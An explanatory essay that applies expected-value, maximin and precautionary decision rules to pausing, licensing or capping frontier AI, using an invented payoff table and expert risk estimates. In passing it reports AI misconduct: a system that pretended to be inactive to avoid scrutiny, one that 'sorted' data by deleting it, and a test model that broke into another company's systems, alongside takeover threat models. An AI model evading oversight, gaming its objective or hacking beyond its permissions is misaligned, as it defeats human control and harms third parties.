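# Worst-Case and Robust Decision Rules for Pausing, Licensing or Capping Frontier AI

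## The choices over frontier AI and the dispute about the odds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training and research that produce their successors. Some of the people who build these models believe that a later generation could cause a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on a civilizational scale, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Others with equal expertise think this is very unlikely. Governments and companies must decide what to do while that disagreement lasts, and decision theory offers several rules for choosing when the odds are disputed. The most familiar rule, maximizing expected value, requires a probability for each outcome, so arguments over AI policy often become arguments over the probability of catastrophe.

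### The options

Policymakers have four broad options. One is to proceed, letting development continue without new binding restrictions. President Donald Trump's policy has leaned this way. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he has signed executive orders to limit state AI regulation and, instead of an industry-wide mandate, has chosen a voluntary partnership in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

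Under a licensing system, a developer must make a required demonstration of safety before it gets permission to train or deploy a model. Voluntary screening is weaker because the developer doesn't need permission. Governments may still restrict some releases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

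A cap limits how much, how fast or how riskily development may proceed, without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same case in an essay. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, in The Business Times, noted that his competitors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's companies unusually agreed with him.

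A pause halts development above a stated level of capability or computing power, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for one in November 2026. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning swarms of autonomous systems able to outcompete humanity, while other AI work continues. That amounts to a pause above a capability level with no end date. Miotti explicitly rejects a cap, arguing that slowing progress toward superintelligence would not reduce the threat.

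The options overlap. A cap on computing power at today's level is effectively a pause, and a license also stops development if it requires evidence of safety that no developer can yet provide.

### Expected value and an invented example

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose the world is in one of two states, and nobody knows which. In the Safe state, frontier development goes well even without new restrictions. In the Dangerous state, unrestricted development ends in catastrophe. The values below run from 0 for catastrophe to 100 for the best result. They are not estimates, and were invented only so that every decision rule can be applied to the same numbers.

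| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| License | 80 | 30 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 |

Proceed yields every benefit in Safe and loses everything in Dangerous. License scores 20 points lower than Proceed in Safe because of testing and delay, and it scores 30 in Dangerous because the checks find the danger late and development stops. Pause scores 40 in both states because nobody builds anything above the stated level. A cap has no row because its payoff depends on the limit. A loose cap would score much like Proceed, and a tight one much like Pause.

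Let p stand for the probability of Dangerous. The expected values are then:

- Proceed: 100(1 − p) + 0p = 100 − 100p
- License: 80(1 − p) + 30p = 80 − 50p
- Pause: 40(1 − p) + 40p = 40

Proceed and License have equal expected value when 100 − 100p = 80 − 50p, which gives p = 0.4. License and Pause tie at p = 0.8. Proceed therefore has the highest expected value if the probability of Dangerous is below 40 percent, License if it is between 40 and 80 percent, and Pause if it is above 80 percent. Two people who accept every number in the table can still want opposite policies if they disagree about p.

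People may also reject the table's values, which set the probability thresholds at which the preferred option changes. Someone who regards catastrophe as far worse than a zero might enter −900 for Proceed in Dangerous, and Proceed would then lose to License once p passed roughly 2 percent (20 divided by 950). If the loss is treated as infinite, any probability above zero rules out proceeding. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal reward makes belief in God the rational bet.

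### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How useful the calculation is depends on how much anyone knows about p. Under risk, in the technical sense, people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. A car insurer can estimate these probabilities from records of past accidents among similar drivers, so expected value suits it well.

Under bounded uncertainty, a person can place the probability p only within a range. If that range is 5 to 30 percent, Proceed has the highest expected value throughout, so a single figure would not change the choice. If it is 30 to 60 percent, the range crosses the threshold at 40 percent, and the option with the highest expected value depends on where p falls.

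Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, is the situation in which the possible outcomes are known but nobody can assign probabilities to them, so expected value cannot be calculated. Many economists deny that anyone is ever in this position. Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. In the example, a regulator who lets development proceed has acted as though p were below 40 percent. But she may have had no grounds for believing that, and inferring a probability from her choice does not give her any.

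Under ignorance, even the possible outcomes are unknown. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) places frontier AI in this category. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what the harm is and how serious it is, but not how often it will occur. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms that advanced AI might do, so there is nothing to attach probabilities to. The paper proposes pairing people who write detailed disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters who estimate the probability of each one and the losses it would cause. American terrorism insurers already do something similar when they estimate, as they are required to, their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Such exercises can reduce the number of unimagined disasters but can never show that none remain. The table above doesn't account for this problem, because it has no column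 for a state that nobody has thought of.

### How far the estimates diverge

Published estimates of the odds differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some of the spread is real disagreement, and some arises because the estimates concern different events and periods and rest on different assumptions about what governments will do.

The latest expert survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between May 19 and June 10, 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. If AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work, the medians are 1, 5 and 10 percent. This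 event differs from catastrophe as defined above because it includes disasters from which civilization might recover and leaves out a loss of control in which few people die.

Earlier exercises asked about extinction directly. In a tournament that the same institute held in late 2022, summarized by Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by AI before 2100. A quarter of these experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting other kinds of events, gave 0.38 percent. Participants had months to argue and a financial incentive to persuade others, but few changed their minds. The gap was wider when the institute brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI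 risk* gives 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics, both for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

The figure politicians quote most readily comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI. The Business Times gives it as a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within the next 30 years. People tend to leave out the period when they quote it. When Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in November 2026, the account in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* mentioned a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity but no date. In September, Hinton had also told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*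 (2026). If the danger stayed constant, 10 percent in each decade would add up to about 27 percent over 30 years, which is above the 10 to 20 percent range. In the same interview, he said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an essay TIME published in October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He expects human actions over a period of two to ten years to settle the outcome, but gives no date for the deaths. He also says the figure is not precise. According to a Russian-language report by Glavred, *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he concluded some years ago that the risk lay between 10 and 90 percent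 and that he could not narrow the range, then decided that the honest course was to take the middle.

Other well-known estimates come with conditions. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50 percent, in an interview described in International Business Times' *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that the chance of losing control within a few decades, not of extinction, is "way above 50%" if there is a completely unfettered race. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's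 main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to his November lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). TVW reports that Yann LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the danger of an unstoppable takeover overblown and thinks centralized control of AI is the bigger threat.

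Conditions like Tegmark's and Christiano's matter for policy because p in the table is the probability that unrestricted development ends in catastrophe. A forecast of what will actually happen differs from p because it already allows for whatever governments may do in the meantime. Some forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Citing their low figures as a reason not to have such rules would be circular.

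With the invented payoffs, Proceed has the highest expected value at Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, and License does at Irving's 50 percent. Each of the three options is best somewhere in Irving's original range of 10 to 90 percent, so that range doesn't settle the choice. Yet Irving calls for a pause now. Either he thinks catastrophe is much worse, relative to the benefits, than it is in the table, or he is not choosing by expected value.

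### Whether such numbers can justify a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor contend that none of these estimates justifies government action. They start from the principle of political legitimacy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the people the policy burdens, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster. They know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic.

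Forecasters usually estimate probabilities from past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as stand-ins, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reliable model can take the place of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance of a civilization-ending asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The risk from AI depends instead on technical progress and governance, which no physical model covers. That leaves personal judgment, which a skeptic might still trust if the forecaster had a good record.

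They argue that a good record at predicting elections cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates remote dangers. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. G would then overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. But F and G differ only on very unlikely events, so their scores would be almost the same. To be 95 percent sure that F would outscore G, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, both standard scoring formulas.

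The argument is sound, but it does not show that the danger from AI is remote. To show that, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasts are biased upward, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with circles already worried about extinction. They grant that there are also reasons to suspect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Their argument depends heavily on placing the burden there. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also doubts the forecasts. She told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that predictions are guesses, and she thinks the superforecasters' low numbers are probably nearer the truth. But she pointed out that the people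 who carry most of the risk are not making the decisions. If she is right, proceeding also imposes something on people who could reasonably refuse it, and the principle of legitimacy no longer applies only to restrictions.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replied to the essay within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He thinks that the principle, taken seriously, would strike down a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and he sees no reason to demand more for AI. He also cites expert opinion, stating that a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. That claim is somewhat too strong if he means the best-known survey of the time, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace and colleagues (2024)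 questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. DailyAI reported that the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent ran from 37.8 to 51.4 percent, which is a majority only at the top of the range.

Tokson also replies that extinction by AI can be broken into three steps, each with precedents. First, someone must develop AI that is more capable than humans in general. Machines already outperform people at chess, Go and many other narrow tasks. Second, the AI must fail to share human goals. His examples include a system that learned to sort data by deleting it and another that pretended to be inactive to avoid scrutiny. Third, humans must die out after being displaced, as many species have since humans came to dominate the planet. Extinctions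 now occur at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. He says an estimator need only multiply the probabilities of the three steps.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the steps before it, but it magnifies disagreement. Someone who puts every step at 40 percent gets about 6 percent, while someone who puts every step at 80 percent gets 51 percent. On the invented payoffs, the first should proceed and the second should license. Tokson has shown that the estimates can be based on precedents, which answers the charge that they are mere feelings, but not that reasonable people working from those precedents would reach similar estimates. The last step is the weakest, since no species on record was driven extinct by something it had built, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected animal extinctions as a guide.

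The evidence for the middle step has grown since 2024. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Smaller harms like these can also help us partly test forecasts that would otherwise be untestable. Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters predict AI-caused losses of every size, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population, in the hope that we can learn about the larger losses from the observable ones. These forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor's F and G would still be hard to tell apart on the largest losses, but we could identify a forecaster who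 badly misjudged the smaller ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor government measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they expect would probably increase the danger. A reader's comment beneath the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Without p, an expected-value calculation cannot support any option, including Proceed. Tokson concludes from the missing odds that regulators should compare policies by their worst outcomes.

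## Maximin: choosing the option with the least bad worst case

Tokson recommends the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule does not use probabilities, so people can apply it when they cannot calculate expected value.

### The rule applied to the example

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in 1950, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give it in its usual form. Let C be the set of options, S the set of possible states of the world, and w(c, s) the value that option c yields in state s. The rule is to choose the c that solves:

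max over c in C of [ min over s in S of w(c, s) ]

Maximin finds each option's lowest value across the states and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In the invented example, the lowest values are 0 for Proceed, 30 for License and 40 for Pause, so maximin picks Pause.

Maximin also needs less information about the outcomes than expected value does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that a person using maximin only has to rank the outcomes from worst to best, not say how far apart they are. Lowering Proceed's Dangerous entry from 0 to −900 shifts the expected-value thresholds, but maximin picks Pause either way.

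The drawback shows up if Proceed's entry in Dangerous changes from 0 to 39, so that unrestricted development causes a serious setback but no catastrophe:

| | Safe | Dangerous | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 39 | 39 |
| License | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Maximin still picks Pause. It gains one point in Dangerous and gives up 60 in Safe. By expected value, Proceed now beats Pause unless the probability of Dangerous exceeds 60/61, or about 98 percent. Raising Proceed's value in Safe to a million would make no difference, because only the worst cases count. Raising the 39 to 41 would flip the choice to Proceed. (License has dropped out altogether, since Proceed now beats it in both states. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard such dominated options before applying any rule.)

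Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's book in 1951, objected to maximin's pessimism and proposed looking instead at regret, the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded.

Maximin is also very sensitive to the list of states. Dominitz and Manski stress that changing the list can change the chosen action, even if everything else stays fixed. Without the Dangerous column, maximin picks Proceed. A far-fetched state can determine the choice under maximin, whereas expected value gives it a tiny weight, so it does little harm. Dominitz and Manski want a realistic list, one that neither rests on unfounded certainty nor includes so many states that the decision maker ignores credible information. They admit that the difficulty then becomes deciding what is realistic.

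### Rawls's conditions

The best-known defense of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who recommended it only for special circumstances. He asked what principles of justice people would choose in what he called the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that a "veil of ignorance" there hides from people their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. Rawls thought they would then have good reason to look at the worst position they might turn out to occupy.

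Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls found maximin plausible. The chooser has no reliable probabilities. She cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept. Sunstein compares the situation to a gamble in which a person can lose but can't really win. Rawls thought that the conditions worked best together, and that the case for maximin was clearest when all three held to the highest degree. He called maximin a rule of thumb and denied that it was self-evident or generally valid.

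These conditions avoid the awkward result above. When Proceed yields 39 in Dangerous, a chooser who follows maximin gives up a 60-point gain, which she presumably cares about, and someone content with 40 can't call 39 unacceptable. Rawls would not have used maximin there. With the original entry of 0, Proceed again has an unacceptable outcome, but the chooser still gives up the 60-point gain by following maximin.

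### Gardiner's precautionary principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the conditions from Rawls's theory of justice to reformulate the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Critics had called the principle vague and paralyzing. Under Gardiner's version, which he named the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, decision makers should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold.

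Sunstein starts from a choice between two options. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The maximin choice is B. He remarks that A might be better if the chance of the $100 were 99.99999 percent, so the example depends on the chooser not knowing the odds. It also depends on the prize being small. Few people would risk being shot for an extra $50, but many accept some danger of death for a large enough reward, so the intuition in favor of B weakens as the $100 grows.

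Gardiner added the condition that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Without it, anyone could block any activity by imagining a disaster it might cause, since maximin gives an imagined disaster as much weight as a well-supported one. His condition addresses the same problem that Dominitz and Manski find in the list of states.

Gardiner's main application was climate change. The climate system is so complex that the size and timing of the damage are uncertain, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, is said to be manageable for the world economy. Gardiner thinks that opponents of climate precautions are really disputing whether these conditions hold. Sunstein does dispute the one about cost. He thinks that following maximin on climate would force governments to spend so much so quickly that higher energy prices would probably bring unemployment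 and poverty, which nobody can treat as a small loss. Gardiner also applied the principle to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster had earlier used maximin to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein says that both examples now look badly out of date and takes them as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner has not captured what people mean by precaution, and that a few practices from navigational systems match our intuitions better. If so, the intuitive appeal of Gardiner's cases is weaker evidence for the rule than he supposed.

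### Sunstein's four objections and his answers

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, and takes them in order of increasing force.

Sunstein first considers the objection that maximin is trivial under these conditions. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, of course it should, and nobody needs a theory to see it. Sunstein largely concedes this. Maximin is attractive under the conditions because the chooser gives up little by following it, but in disputed cases precaution requires large sacrifices. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Eliminating the worst cases of every possible pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely. A defender who wants maximin to settle cases like these must drop the condition that the chooser cares little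 for further gains, and Sunstein thinks the argument for dropping it is far from obvious.

Economists who criticized Rawls objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose by maximin, because anyone else would accept a slightly lower guarantee for a large enough prospect of gain. Suppose option A gives a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome, while option B gives a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks B, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example supplies probabilities, and that he defends maximin only for cases where nobody has them. He allows that the objection regains force under bounded uncertainty. If officials know only that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, an unqualified maximin rule could still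 require them to eliminate the risk.

This concession limits who can reasonably apply maximin to AI. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 percent. Anyone who thinks the true figure is close to that, even without a precise number, has good reason to reject maximin. The rule is a reasonable option only for people who cannot rule out much higher figures.

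The third objection is Friedman's claim that people always act as if they had probabilities. Sunstein agrees that we can infer probabilities from choices, but points out that we could do the same with his two Labradors, who also decide how to respond to cars and strange noises, and nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing blue wins $1,000 and drawing green loses $1,000. A person may take the bet or refuse it, and neither choice reveals how many balls are blue. He thinks the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is similar, and doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether it is 10, 20 or 60 percent.

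The objection Sunstein finds strongest is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often work from frequencies, and when they can't, they can usually give a range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1 and 5 percent. Within a range they can sometimes use break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion, officials should adopt it whatever the odds within that range. Sunstein grants most of this but replies that rare cases still arise and that we are living with some of them now. Break-even analysis also fails when a technology's possible costs run from nothing to human extinction and its possible benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars, which is roughly how participants in the AI debate describe AI.

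### What the worst case costs to avoid

Before using maximin, Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. A chooser following maximin takes the first. That is a good choice if −6 means death, but a poor one if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. Similarly, if allowing a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, Sunstein would not use maximin to justify a ban.

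In the original table, moving from Proceed to License raises the worst case by 30 points and lowers the payoff in Safe by 20. Moving from License to Pause raises the worst case by only 10 more and lowers the payoff in Safe by another 40. Sunstein's questions therefore support License over Proceed, and they weigh against Pause unless those last 10 points represent something vital. His answer is more moderate than strict maximin's because he also counts the gains.

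But the comparison implicitly depends on probabilities. Someone who decides that 30 points in Dangerous outweigh 20 in Safe is in effect judging that the probability of Dangerous is above 40 percent, the point at which Proceed and License have equal expected value. Likewise, rejecting Pause because 40 points in Safe outweigh 10 in Dangerous implies a probability of Dangerous below 80 percent. Weighing magnitudes without odds is convincing only when one side is so much larger that almost any odds would give the same answer. As Sunstein acknowledges, it also requires people to agree on how bad each outcome is, not just on how the outcomes rank. This brings back the dispute over whether catastrophe scores 0 or −900, which strict maximin avoided.

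Sunstein gives another reason to consider the cost of eliminating worst cases. A society might face 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that could each prove catastrophic, with unknown odds, alongside other serious hazards with known odds of up to 90 percent. If it spent heavily to eliminate every potential catastrophe, it might have nothing left to address the harms that were almost sure to happen. He adds that, in experiments on how to distribute goods, most people reject both the highest average and Rawls's rule of favoring the worst off. They prefer the highest average subject to a floor below which nobody may fall. In the running table, a floor of 25 would rule out Proceed and leave License ahead of Pause on expected value at any probability below 80 percent. A floor of 35 would leave only Pause. The choice therefore depends mostly on where the floor is set, which people would have to argue about.

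### Tokson's argument that AI is a prime case

Tokson briefly applied the argument to AI in his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) give a longer version, with four steps, in their law review article *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

Arbel and colleagues start from the premise that the future of AI is uncertain. They answer skeptics, who say officials should ignore dangers nobody can predict, by pointing out that the benefits regulation might delay are equally hard to predict. This is a fair reply to someone who discounts the dangers and counts the benefits in full, but it gives no reason to prefer avoiding the dangers to securing the benefits.

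The next premise is that, according to experts, AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe, which Tokson supports with surveys of AI researchers. This seems to conflict with the premise of uncertainty, because Tokson also claims that people can estimate the risk roughly, step by step. If those estimates are good enough to act on, regulators could use expected value instead of maximin. The better reading is that the surveys show that the danger is realistic, in Gardiner's sense, but not how probable it is, which makes the two premises consistent.

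Tokson then needs a premise connecting uncertainty and possible catastrophe to a rule of choice. He says that in these conditions policymakers can maximize welfare by choosing the policy with the best worst outcome. Arbel and colleagues say only that a maximin strategy may do so, citing Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020). But that article's published abstract says that maximin is generally not a good idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, and the version on Harvard Law School's website calls it "a terrible idea". Sunstein lists four circumstances in which the rule is attractive. In two of them, where the worst case is either fairly probable or so bad that it dominates the calculation, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating it. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", distributions in which very bad outcomes are more probable than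 usual. Even there, he warns, the rule is hard to justify when precaution would be very costly or would eliminate very large gains. And if probabilities are truly missing, nobody can show that maximin maximizes welfare in any ordinary sense, because there is no expected welfare to compare.

Finally, Tokson assumes that regulation improves the worst case, and so concludes that meaningful regulation is better than either leaving the industry alone or waiting flexibly for more information. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny the assumption, since they expect restrictions on development to increase the danger. If they are right, maximin favors fewer restrictions. Officials therefore need evidence about the worst case under each option before they can apply the rule.

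The policies that Tokson and his colleagues support are also less strict than their argument implies. Arbel and colleagues say that they do not aim to ban AI research, and propose a licensing system. Tokson describes California's SB 1047, a proposed law imposing basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. Maximin recommends the stricter option, Pause, when it is available, because its worst case of 40 beats License's 30 and Proceed's 0. It recommends License only if Pause is unavailable. Arbel and colleagues do compare regulation with a baseline of no meaningful regulation, and ask whether more would be justified at the margin. Maximin supports more regulation in that comparison, but they give no reason within the rule for stopping at a license.

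### Does AI meet Rawls's conditions?

One condition for using maximin is that no reliable probabilities are available. AI comes close to meeting this condition, since the published estimates are so far apart. But disagreement among experts is not quite the same as a lack of knowledge. Someone who trusts the superforecasters has a usable upper bound, while someone who accepts Irving's old range of 10 to 90 percent has almost no guidance.

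Carpenter and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that analysts cannot list the catastrophic events that would need probabilities. They blame this partly on what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. Rawls's condition assumes that the chooser at least knows the possible outcomes. In this example, an unforeseen disaster could lower the worst cases of License and Pause, and so reduce their advantage over Proceed, whose worst case is already 0, the bottom of the scale.

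Worst-case reasoning may not need this condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown odds from risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. Risk-avoidance could explain why Irving wants a pause although his 50 percent favors License on expected value. If he weighted the worst outcome at a little over 1.6 times its probability, he would treat 50 percent as more than 80 percent, and Pause would win. With the same weighting, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent would become about 16 to 32 percent, and Proceed would still win. The risk-avoidance version therefore loses the main attraction of maximin, which is that maximin works without an agreed probability.

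**Little concern for further gains** is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Supporters of AI expect it to cure diseases and make people much richer, and Sunstein warns that new technologies may offer "miracles" that are the mirror image of the worst cases. In the table, a pause guarantees 40 when 100 is possible. Gardiner could say that precaution against climate change was affordable, but no one can say confidently that forgoing advanced AI would mean giving up little.

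Arbel and colleagues reply that many of the benefits come with harms, such as economic growth that displaces workers or better prediction that entrenches discrimination. That lowers Proceed's 100, but not close to 40. They also argue that human life is already extremely valuable and that people will go on inventing things without super-capable AI. This is nearer to what Rawls had in mind, because it implies that the guaranteed minimum is good enough. A person in reasonable health in a rich country may well agree. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help to cure has much more to gain above the minimum, and a government choosing for both cannot assume that its citizens care little about such gains.

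They also argue that humanity has a moral duty to avoid extinction even if that means giving up great benefits, and that future generations can always speed up if they judge that the balance has changed. Unlike extinction, delay is reversible, although people who die while waiting get nothing from a later acceleration. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes Rawls's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, which fits this moral argument. AI easily meets the condition on that reading. But the size of the gains then no longer matters, so anyone who thinks that a small enough chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for large enough gains will reject the condition.

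The scope of the restriction also affects how much people give up. Miotti would ban superintelligence and let other AI work continue, so people would lose only the benefits that superintelligence adds to those of ordinary AI. They would lose far more if all AI research stopped. A narrow pause therefore comes closer to meeting the condition than a broad one, but the condition is still hard to meet because supporters of AI development expect the greatest benefits from the most capable systems.

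Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. Arbel and colleagues compare it to all the deaths of the COVID-19 pandemic happening in one hour, and then again every hour for months until nobody is left, and they think losing humanity's future would be even worse. Most people would also find a permanent loss of control over AI hard to accept.

In the table, though, this condition excludes only Proceed. License yields 30 in Dangerous, which is bad but not catastrophic. Pure maximin picks Pause over License because its worst case is 40 rather than 30. Rawls's version would leave the choice between them open if 30 is tolerable.

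A more suspicious reader will say that the 30 is too generous, because a license's worst case is that the tests miss the danger and the model is approved. Suppose Dangerous splits into a state in which the tests work and one in which they fail:

| | Safe | Dangerous, tests work | Dangerous, tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| License | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 40 |

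Proceed and License now have the same worst case, so maximin treats a license with imperfect tests as no better than no license. This is hard to accept, since tests that catch most dangers are worth having. To avoid this result, a supporter of licensing must show that a complete failure of the tests is unrealistic, or tolerate some chance of catastrophe.

### When waiting to learn is imprudent

Despite these objections, Sunstein concludes in his 2024 article that it is reasonable to take strong protective measures when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". He names AI among the examples, and he accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions. He offers this as a judgment because he thinks decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases.

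Waiting may let people learn what could happen, and then how probable it is, before they choose. Until 2023, the US government's guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis suggested that they consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, while noting that delay also has drawbacks. Sunstein's example is the coronavirus pandemic, in which putting off regulation could have meant a great many deaths. Waiting is imprudent if the harm may come before the information does, or if nobody could repair it afterward. Both conditions apply to AI on Irving's view that the outcome will be settled within two to ten years.

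The main alternative to regulating in advance is weak against the worst case. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American think tank AEI, starts from the same uncertainty and recommends rules for specific uses and ways of redressing harm when it occurs. The writer Adam Thierer goes further and favors "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes as limiting government to enforcing existing law and helping industry regulate itself. Redress works well for a biased hiring program, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

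Arbel and colleagues want approval to start earlier, with oversight of a system's design, objectives, training, testing and deployment, because some errors may be impossible to fix later. They cite an accident at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the goal of a training run, and the model learned to produce the text that people rated worst. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model did no serious damage, but a check at release could come too late for a far more capable system.

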